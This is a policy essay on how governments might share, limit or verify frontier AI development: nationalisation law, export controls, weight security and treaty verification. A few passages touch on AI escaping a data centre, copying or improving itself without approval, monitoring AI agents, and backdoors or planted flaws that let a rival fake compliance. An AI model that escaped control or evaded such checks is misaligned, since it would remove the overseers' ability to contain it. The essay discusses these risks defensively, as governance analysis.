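Better internal controls could help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised auditors and a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. It also recommends preparing plans for stolen weights and for an attempt by insiders to seize power. The team estimating the risks would need to report to someone outside the project, which in MacAskill's design could be the other eight governments.

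The opposite worry is that the project would be too slow, and that a competitor could catch up while the governments argued over procurement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) replies that the other countries would influence only a few decisions and the United States would run everything else. This is the best idea in the plan, because it gets much of the benefit of shared control with little delay. But the governments would first have to set the project up. Intelsat had a willing superpower and no serious competitor, and it still took two years to negotiate and nearly five more to cover the globe. That is far longer than the present American lead in AI.

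MacAskill expects governments to move faster if they come to believe an intelligence explosion is near, though he thinks American leaders are more likely to keep seeing AI as something like electricity or the internet. He wants the details of a shared project ready in case opinion shifts suddenly. He has also become less sure that such a project is desirable, because he now thinks it more likely that an explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If he is right about both, there would be much less reason to take frontier AI away from the companies that build it. Bostrom would leave it with those companies and let investors and governments around the world buy shares in them.

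## Do property rights stand in the way of sharing AI?

Frontier AI belongs to private companies and their shareholders, whereas the atomic bombs of 1946 belonged to the US government. A government that wanted to share frontier AI would have to buy it, take it, hire the people who build it or persuade the owners to give others access. Expropriation, in which a government takes private property with or without payment, is possible in both the United States and China, but in the United States it is expensive and a president cannot do it alone.

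### What the companies own

The law gives model weights little protection, even though they are valuable. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover specific inventions, but most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. The remaining protection is trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because its owner keeps it from competitors. A trade secret stops being property once it becomes public. Governments in a shared project could pass weights among themselves in confidence, but one leak onto the internet would end the owner's property right.

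Chips and data centres are ordinary property, but they often belong to someone other than the AI company. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic has promised to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. A government that bought Anthropic would get the weights, the methods and the obligation to make those payments, but much of the hardware would still belong to the company's suppliers, and the staff could resign immediately.

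The shared projects proposed so far would need very different things from the owners.

| Design | What governments would need | Likely way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| World authority on the 1946 model | Frontier data centres, weights and methods | Compulsory purchase under new laws |
| *A Narrow Path* | The only right to work above a set limit, plus staff and chips | A ban on private work, then hiring and building |
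| Belfield's allied partnership | First call on new chips, and companies willing to join | Purchase contracts |
| Intelsat for AGI | A developer's services, and data centres in several countries | A contract, with a ban on frontier training elsewhere |
| Bostrom's worldwide shareholding | Nothing | Investors buy shares |

### Taking a company under American law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Courts accept almost any plausible purpose as a public use, so an AI company would mostly be disputing the amount of compensation, which is normally market value.

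The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it assessed competitors' products. The law guaranteed the secrecy of such data from 1972 to 1978, so using data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data submitted earlier or later, and therefore no reasonable expectation that it would stay secret.

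A law that licensed AI developers could use this distinction by giving them notice at the start that the government might share their submissions with partner countries. Musser warns that some scholars think the government cannot make a company give up its property as a condition of a licence. Few cases have tested this. A court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets only once, in a case about a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. Elon Musk's company xAI tried the argument against a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block that law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any actual secret.

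A president would almost certainly need an act of Congress to nationalise an AI company, even if the government planned to settle compensation later. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had allowed seizures under certain conditions, which Truman had not met, and it had earlier rejected a broader power to seize plants in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when the president defies its wishes. Later courts have relied heavily on his opinion.

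The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president considerable power short of ownership. It originally let the government requisition property too, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the president can still move government orders ahead of a company's other orders, which happens regularly. The president can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, but the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

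The government nearly tested these broader powers in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic for refusing to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the government had a slightly stronger legal case than Anthropic if it wanted the existing model without those conditions. Its case would be weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, because that looks like ordering a product the company does not make. Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat, and had instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its models across the government. Using the act to give a company's weights to foreign governments would stretch it much further than Hegseth proposed.

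Congress could also try to take part of a company without paying. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that AI companies hand over half of their stock, arguing that they built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) both object that this would violate the Fifth Amendment, and Cato adds that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem. The government could avoid the problem by bargaining with the company. In August 2025, the chipmaker Intel agreed to give the Trump administration a stake of about 10%, mostly in return for grants the government had already promised.

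Stopping a company from training AI costs a government far less than taking the company over. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered American gold mines to close, so that miners and equipment would go to metals the war effort needed more. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines. A ban on training above some limit would be similar. Courts would probably weigh the lost value, what investors had reasonably expected and the kind of action the government had taken. Anthropic's shareholders could point to $900 billion of computing contracts that made sense only if training continued. But their case would be hard to win, because the company could still sell its existing models. Property rights are therefore a much smaller obstacle to limiting AI than to owning it jointly.

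Congress has created a public monopoly over a dangerous technology once before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new commission ownership of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it. The act revoked patents that were useful only for making bombs or their fuel, and promised to compensate the owners. Companies stayed in the industry as contractors, such as General Electric, which ran the plutonium works at Hanford. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964. The 1946 act is a good precedent for Congress's power to do the same with AI, but a poor guide to the cost, because the government had already paid for nearly the whole atomic industry.

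### Beijing's hold on its companies

China's leading AI companies are also mostly private, and its constitution promises compensation when the state takes private property. But Beijing rarely needs to take companies' property, because it has other ways to influence them. The Communist Party has branches inside large companies. State funds hold "golden shares", often only 1%, in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and these can come with a board seat. A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist the state's intelligence work. Chinese courts are also unlikely to rule against the leadership the way the US Supreme Court ruled against Truman.

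The Chinese state also controls what technology may leave the country. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence. This gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. Congress later ordered ByteDance to sell or face a ban, and in December 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the company's argument that the law was an unconstitutional taking of its property.

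If the two governments agreed to pool their AI, China could probably get its companies to join within weeks, while the United States was still negotiating with shareholders or waiting for Congress. China could withdraw its companies just as quickly, but it could not take back any model weights they had already published.

### What a buy-out would cost

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, raising the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

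The US government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, including around $900 billion on defence. Buying Anthropic at the December price would cost nearly a third of that year's total spending, or almost two and a half years of defence spending. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay about $87 billion a year in interest, though any profits Anthropic made could be set against that. OpenAI and Google, which are only slightly behind, would still be privately owned.

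Waiting could make the purchase more expensive. A government is most likely to want an AI company when it believes an intelligence explosion is near, and investors who believed the same would already have bid up the shares. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* instead proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors lose faith in them. That would be much cheaper, but investors had not lost faith in Anthropic in November, when they ordered several times as many shares as the company was selling, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*.

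MacAskill's international project would hire a company instead of buying one. Anthropic's share price reflects the profits that investors expect from all its customers for decades, while the project would need to pay only for the work of building certain models. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. Paying that entire bill would cost the project about a thirtieth as much as buying the company.

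Governments have hired companies for such work before. In the Manhattan Project, DuPont built the Hanford plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Anthropic's shareholders would want far more, especially because the same treaty would stop the company from training frontier models for itself. The members would also have to agree in the contract who would own the new weights, and the company's staff would keep the know-how whatever the terms. Even so, a generous contract would cost much less than a buy-out, and the members would not have to acquire anyone's property.

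### Property rights as a way of sharing

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, treats property rights as the way to share AI. In this model, one or more companies develop AGI under the host government's safety rules, and people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. If the law makes these companies hard to expropriate, their foreign shareholders are hard to shut out.

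Bostrom would even encourage strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. The company could issue classes of shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and reserve the classes with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. These numbers are illustrative, but under such a structure a shareholder's portion of the votes can be very different from its portion of the profits. If founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held single-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

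To make expropriation harder, American leaders would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would put many of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the American government broke these promises. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to defend everyone's property rights. The habits and laws that protect property already exist, and Bostrom thinks they may prove sturdier than an institution invented for AGI. He does not claim much confidence in the model, which he intends for the period before full superintelligence.

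He also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. His estimate for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. For comparison, he assumes that a nationalised project would give every American an equal stake and nobody else any. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so its coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Open investment would therefore be slightly less unequal, and he expects taxes on profits and dividends in many countries to increase that difference.

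Bostrom's comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. If the nationalised project gave a fraction *s* of its profits in equal parts to everyone abroad, its coefficient would fall to about 0.96 − *s*, so giving away 5% would be enough to match open investment. MacAskill's project would do much better than either, with a coefficient of about 0.6, if each country divided its stake equally among its own people and the third of the shares outside the founding group reached everyone else equally. These assumptions are generous, but no more so than the one about Americans. Bostrom's figure for open investment also assumes that the owners of AI shares would resemble the owners of shares in general, which could not be true if a government barred a large country from investing. The poorest half of humanity would own almost nothing under either of the arrangements he compares.

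### Can a host government restrain itself?

If the US government took a foreign shareholder's stake, the shareholder would have to sue in an American court. This is decent protection in peacetime, because since 1931 the Supreme Court has applied the Fifth Amendment to the property of foreigners from friendly countries. It offers much less protection in wartime. The United States seized the American business of the German company Bayer during the First World War and auctioned it in 1918. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves even though they were not at war with Russia. A 20% Chinese stake in Anthropic would have cost about $435 billion in December 2026, which China could afford from its foreign reserves of more than $3 trillion. But the US government could quickly freeze the stake, most likely during the crisis in which China needed it.

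The host government can also restrict the product without taking any shares. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them from all customers to be sure of complying. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned investors that similar ones could return, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Anthropic IPO丨招股書* reports. Fortune (2026) observed that investors now had to consider a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. Promises against nationalisation would not have helped, because no one lost any shares.

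Rivals may not be able to buy a meaningful stake. Bostrom acknowledges that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can block foreigners from gaining control of a sensitive company and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. It can also limit their votes and access to information. Since January 2025, American rules have also barred Americans from making many private investments in Chinese companies that train very large models, though they may still buy publicly traded shares. Foreigners who buy Alibaba's shares in New York own part of a Cayman Islands company that controls some of the Chinese business only through contracts.

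Bostrom compares AI companies with defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which have stayed private although the government is their main customer and supervises them closely. He thinks AI companies would be more exposed because they might make enormous profits while putting people out of work. He also accepts that China would probably keep its own AI projects even if it owned part of an American one, but he claims it would have less reason to hurry than if it were shut out entirely.

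That is plausible for a government that mainly fears missing out on the wealth. In the illustrative game described earlier, shares would raise *L*, the value a country gets if its rival wins safely. A government that fears military domination would gain much less, because its dividends would depend on the goodwill of the country it fears.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's IPO partly tested Bostrom's model. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, roughly 6% of the company at the offer price. Small investors could apply in several countries, including Britain (Law360, *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*) and Australia (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Opens Australian Retail Offer for Planned Nasdaq IPO Amid AI Scrutiny*, 2026).

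Citing Bloomberg, Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred mainland Chinese and Hong Kong institutional investors from its IPO, and that several banks rejected their orders because of American arms-export rules. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) had reported similar exclusions in June, when Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX was going public. Bostrom most wanted to include these investors, because their country might otherwise race or resort to sabotage.

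Those who did buy shares got very little control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single special share, held by a company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders, carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. The ordinary shares together have the other 49.9%. Anthropic told investors that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The only exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public.

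Shareholders elect only three of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. The other four are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS. Zinner notes that the existing trustees appoint new ones, so shareholders have no say in who they are. If a foreign government bought a fifth of the company, it would have a right to a fifth of the profits but could lose every vote. This arrangement may protect the company's mission from impatient investors and hostile governments, but it gives other countries no means of restraining the leading developer.

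The distribution of profits is closer to what Bostrom had in mind. Anthropic put about 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund, and the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. If they keep the pledge, the causes they choose will largely determine how widely the gains spread.

Chinese investors could still get a small share of those gains by buying stock in Amazon or Google's parent, Alphabet, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, according to Zinner. Bostrom counts such indirect ownership as a diluted version of the model. It would give the investors no influence over Anthropic, because Amazon's and Google's shares in the company carry no general vote.

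## Do national security concerns rule out sharing AI with a rival?

A Chinese shareholder in an American AI company would receive dividends but learn nothing about how its models work. In a joint project, each side would have to share some of what it knows, much of which has military uses. The skill that let Mythos Preview find a flaw in HAWK, for example, could help a government repair its own encryption or break someone else's. Because of China's policy of civil-military fusion, American officials would have to assume that anything shared with a Chinese laboratory could reach the Chinese armed forces. Chinese officials would have the same worry about American companies with Pentagon contracts.

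*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four ways in which joint safety research could backfire. It might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than the leader. It might reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It might also give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

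Despite these dangers, American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing invented deep residual networks, a design that made much larger neural networks practical to train. Both countries' AI industries benefited, which is why some people value such cooperation and others distrust it.

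### What the two countries could share

The table ranks items from least to most dangerous to share. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows cover a wide range.

| What one side would share | What the rival could gain | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | News that something went wrong, and perhaps a hint about a weakness | Low |
| Test methods | Better measurements, and sometimes ways to get more out of a model | Low for general tests, high for tests of weapons or hacking skills |
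| Safety techniques | Safer models, which are often more useful too | Varies with the technique |
| Training methods | The ability to build stronger models | High |
| Chips | More computing power, in proportion to the number delivered | High |
| Model weights | The model itself, immediately | Highest |

A government can usually give a warning without explaining the details, as American agencies did with the encryption weaknesses in December 2026. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that incident reporting and risk management protocols may be safer subjects than technical work. Bucknall and colleagues also favour protocols, because writing down what both sides already know reveals little. But they would add one technical subject, research on ways to check claims about AI systems. A rival might plant a flaw in the checking tools that let it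 fake compliance, so they suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Sharing methods for testing AI models with a rival can pose a security risk. Testers try to get the best performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it could be, and their techniques may work just as well for ordinary users. Asking models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A developer who wants a model to have hacking or weapons skills can also use tests of those skills to measure and improve them. Tests of whether a model makes false statements carry much less risk.

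A supplier can count the chips it sells to a rival and can stop selling them. A training method is harder to take back, though the rival might have discovered it on its own. Model weights are riskier to share than either because the recipient can use them at once and copy them without limit.

### American chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. Its October 2022 rule required licences to sell the best AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded by designing slightly slower chips that fell outside the limits. A year later BIS changed the limits and extended the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the extension as a measure against circumvention.

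In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

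President Trump then loosened the controls on chips. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% cut for the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse such sales and required it to review them case by case. For each chip, the maker could ship to China and Macau at most half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

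These conditions still allowed large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to send 500,000 to China. By comparison, a Commerce Department official thought Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. BIS already required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. BIS moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026, as Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. Trump often takes or threatens such action before meetings with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule also followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

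Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H200s would take about five months to perform the operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, and nearly seven years to match Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The rule therefore leaves room for small projects but would block frontier training, which is its stated purpose, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

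BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned data centres there. The same rule formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights. The United States therefore ended 2026 with detailed controls on chips but no export category specifically for model weights, the most dangerous item in the table, although general restrictions on weapons and military uses still applied.

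### Secrets and foreign staff

Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic know is confidential but not classified, because the US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even if a private person works it out. A thorough test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may therefore contain secrets that the developer's own staff cannot see, let alone a Chinese partner.

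American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. Under this "deemed export" rule, a company in California may need a licence before it shows certain chip designs to a Chinese engineer. The rule exempts permanent residents, and export controls generally do not cover published research. The easiest way for an American laboratory to share a safety method with China is therefore to publish it. A joint laboratory would need lawyers to check which of its unpublished work is controlled.

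### China's controls

Beijing has its own list of technologies that companies may not export without permission, which it used to gain a veto over the sale of TikTok's algorithm. Its rare-earth rules of October 2025 went further. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because American technology helped to make them, and China claimed similar authority over foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would have reviewed applications to export case by case if they involved the most advanced chips or AI with possible military uses. China suspended these rules before they had much effect, but they showed that it could imitate American controls.

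China has also tried to stop people from taking AI knowledge abroad. News reports in 2025 said that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how widely such limits apply. If they are widespread, they keep away the people American scientists would most need to meet to work out what the two countries could safely share.

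### Do export controls help or hurt?

The first argument for chip export controls is that they protect the lead a country would need in order to slow down for safety. A shortage of chips is the main constraint on Chinese developers. Chips would matter even more in an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers a country could run would depend on how many chips it had. If Washington sold China half a million good chips, China could run more of these researchers.

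Chinese models stayed about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, with controls in force throughout. The controls may have achieved little, or the gap might have closed without them. The controls were also leaky, since smuggling, rented chips and distillation all helped Chinese developers, so the record doesn't show how well strict controls would work.

Critics reply, correctly, that every restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips. But Beijing was paying for a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and it has sometimes discouraged its companies from buying American chips that Washington allowed. The controls have probably sped up China's drive for self-reliance rather than caused it. They may still hurt the United States in the long run, because once China can make enough good chips at home, Washington will have less to withhold and will find it harder to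 know how many China has.

The effect on trust is a stronger objection. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry made that accusation against Washington after the November rule. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, and angry statements are routine after new controls. The summit still went ahead, so controls evidently do not make talks impossible, but they make it harder for Chinese officials to argue that American safety proposals are not another attempt to hold China back.

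CNAS recommends keeping American technology out of Chinese AI development while opening channels to Beijing to discuss AGI. It says policymakers will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination rather than choose one. That is sensible, but it would work better if Washington said what China could do to get the controls relaxed, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions if it expects the controls to last forever. The United States sold access to the H200 chip for a share of the revenue, but it might have asked for limits on dangerous AI development instead.

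### Guarding the weights in a joint project

Dividing the key among governments would not protect a shared project's weights inside the data centres that ran the model. If a thief has a probability *q* of succeeding at any one site in a year, and the *n* sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 2%, the annual risk of at least one breach is 2% for one site and about 17% for nine. Over five years, it rises to about 10% for one site and 60% for nine. These figures assume that sites are independent and equally secure, but real sites would be neither. A flaw in shared software could expose all of them, and a skilled spy would target the weakest first. The risk depends more on the number of sites holding usable weights than on the number of members, so a government could have a vote and use the model without keeping a copy.

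The project could also make the weights slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the building. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights stored at one byte each, could be copied out in about 37 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If the building's only outgoing connection carried one megabit per second, copying the model would take more than eight months. That connection could still send text answers to several hundred people at once, which might be enough for a government research project but not for a company with millions of customers.

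A slow connection would not stop someone from carrying the model weights out on a disk. The project would also need to search people and equipment at the doors, require two people for sensitive work, vet its staff, check its hardware for hidden flaws, and hire skilled attackers to test these defenses. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights, including ways for outsiders to check a site's security without seeing the weights.

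None of this would help much against a government that hosted one of the data centres. If China hosted the best model, the United States would have to assume that China could eventually copy it. A joint project that included both countries would have to either accept that both would get the weights or run the model only where China could not reach the weights. Chinese leaders would have the same objection to sites on American soil.

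### Locks for an enemy's weapons

Permissive action links (PALs) are an encouraging example of sharing on a smaller scale. These Cold War locks on nuclear weapons could be opened only with a code from a higher authority. The United States developed them partly because it kept weapons in allied countries, where a rebellious unit or a rogue officer might have seized one. In the early 1960s it shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union.

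Sharing nuclear weapon locks with the Soviets made sense because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could have killed millions of Americans, while a lock did not make a Soviet missile more accurate or its warhead more powerful. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. They had a little military value, since a government that trusts its locks can safely spread its weapons among more units, but the gain in safety was much larger.

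Later locks on nuclear weapons were more complicated and harder to share. The Clinton administration reportedly refused to give the technology to China in the 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Some officials raised the same objection when Washington considered helping Pakistan after 2001, and Pakistanis worried that American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch". Chinese engineers would have the same worry about American safety software they could not inspect. RAND also concludes from the history of these locks that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

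Many AI safety methods also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. RLHF makes harmful answers less likely, but it also helped turn models that only continued text into assistants that people wanted to use. Similarly, a company with monitoring that reliably caught its AI agents' mistakes would need fewer people to watch them and could run many more agents, including ones that write software for the army.

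A government could weigh the safety gain from sharing a method against the help it gives a rival. Suppose a method would cut the chance of a disaster at a Chinese laboratory from 5% to 4%, and the US government considered such a disaster as bad as Chinese domination. Sharing would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of Chinese domination by less than one percentage point. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but RLHF is safe to discuss today because Chinese developers already use it and would gain almost nothing from another explanation. It would be much harder to decide whether to share a new method that made agents both safer and much more capable.

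Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing techniques that stop an AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided that sharing them reduces the overall risk and reveals no secrets. These techniques come closest to PALs, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese data centre could threaten Americans too, and containing it would not make it more capable. American intelligence agencies would probably object, because the same safeguards might make it harder for them to steal or sabotage Chinese models. But Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their best models, so the agencies would lose less.

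## Could a limit on AI development be agreed and checked?

The United States and China might agree to limit how powerful a model either may build, even if neither would trust the other with its models' weights. Each would keep its own companies and chips. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles this way during the Cold War, with each side keeping its own launchers and counting the other's. Such an agreement needs less trust than a shared project, but each side would still be tempted to cheat. Much therefore depends on verification, which is how each side checks that the other is complying.

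### What the proposals would limit

The strictest proposal, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using existing models. They would limit the size of training runs and restrict research, since a better method can make a small run dangerous. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

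*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends slowing AI down for about a decade. It presents the plan as a year-by-year story, which is not meant as a forecast. In the story, an American president makes a deal with China in the late 2020s to ban intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies keep training stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together, then stop for some years at roughly the level of the best human experts. Each government regulates its own companies, but research data centres publish their logs for anyone to read.

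Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed the plan's chances on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his coauthors think there is a 5–20% chance of something like the plan happening. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives their range as 3–15%, and reports their estimate of a 48% chance that such an agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

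William MacAskill has sketched a much smaller commitment. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come, guided by technical tests and economic indicators. During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other urgent matters. Any country that verifiably paused too, and did not steal model weights, could send delegates.

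Other proposals adapt existing arms treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The nuclear treaty let five countries, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries that promised not to build any. An AI treaty on that pattern would restrict countries such as Brazil but not the two leaders. The chemical treaty is the better model for restraining a leader because it applies the same ban to every member.

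| Proposal | What it limits | Who joins | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Agreement, as soon as possible |
| Plan A | Fast automated AI research, then ability itself | The United States and China, later most major countries | A president who decides the race is out of control |
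| MacAskill's convention | All frontier development, for a month | The United States, and any country that also pauses | An expert panel's decision |
| 2023 compute cap | Training above a set amount of compute | Any country | Ratification |

MacAskill's one-month pause would disadvantage the leader least, because a month is much shorter than the American lead. It would also come when the danger was easiest to see. But a month is too short to build the equipment for checking a treaty, so unless governments had started building it years earlier, the delegates could sign little that anyone could verify.

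### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

| Step | Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centres | Sales records, factory audits, site visits | How many chips each side has, and where | Smuggled chips | Mostly, if governments and chipmakers cooperate |
| Find undeclared ones | Satellites, electricity records, spies, whistleblowers | Large hidden sites | Small or well-disguised sites | Partly |
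| Establish what chips are running | Network limits, taps on cables, features built into chips | Large training runs, and eventually the work itself | Work that looks like ordinary use | Only as prototypes |
| Respond to a breach | Protests, sanctions, switching off or destroying chips | Whether the parties meant what they said | Breaches too doubtful to punish | Sanctions do, but remote switches do not exist at scale |

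Computing power is the natural thing to count because frontier AI cannot do without it (United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, 2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the count would work. The two countries would put auditors in chip factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would trace older chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move them to data centres that the other country could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

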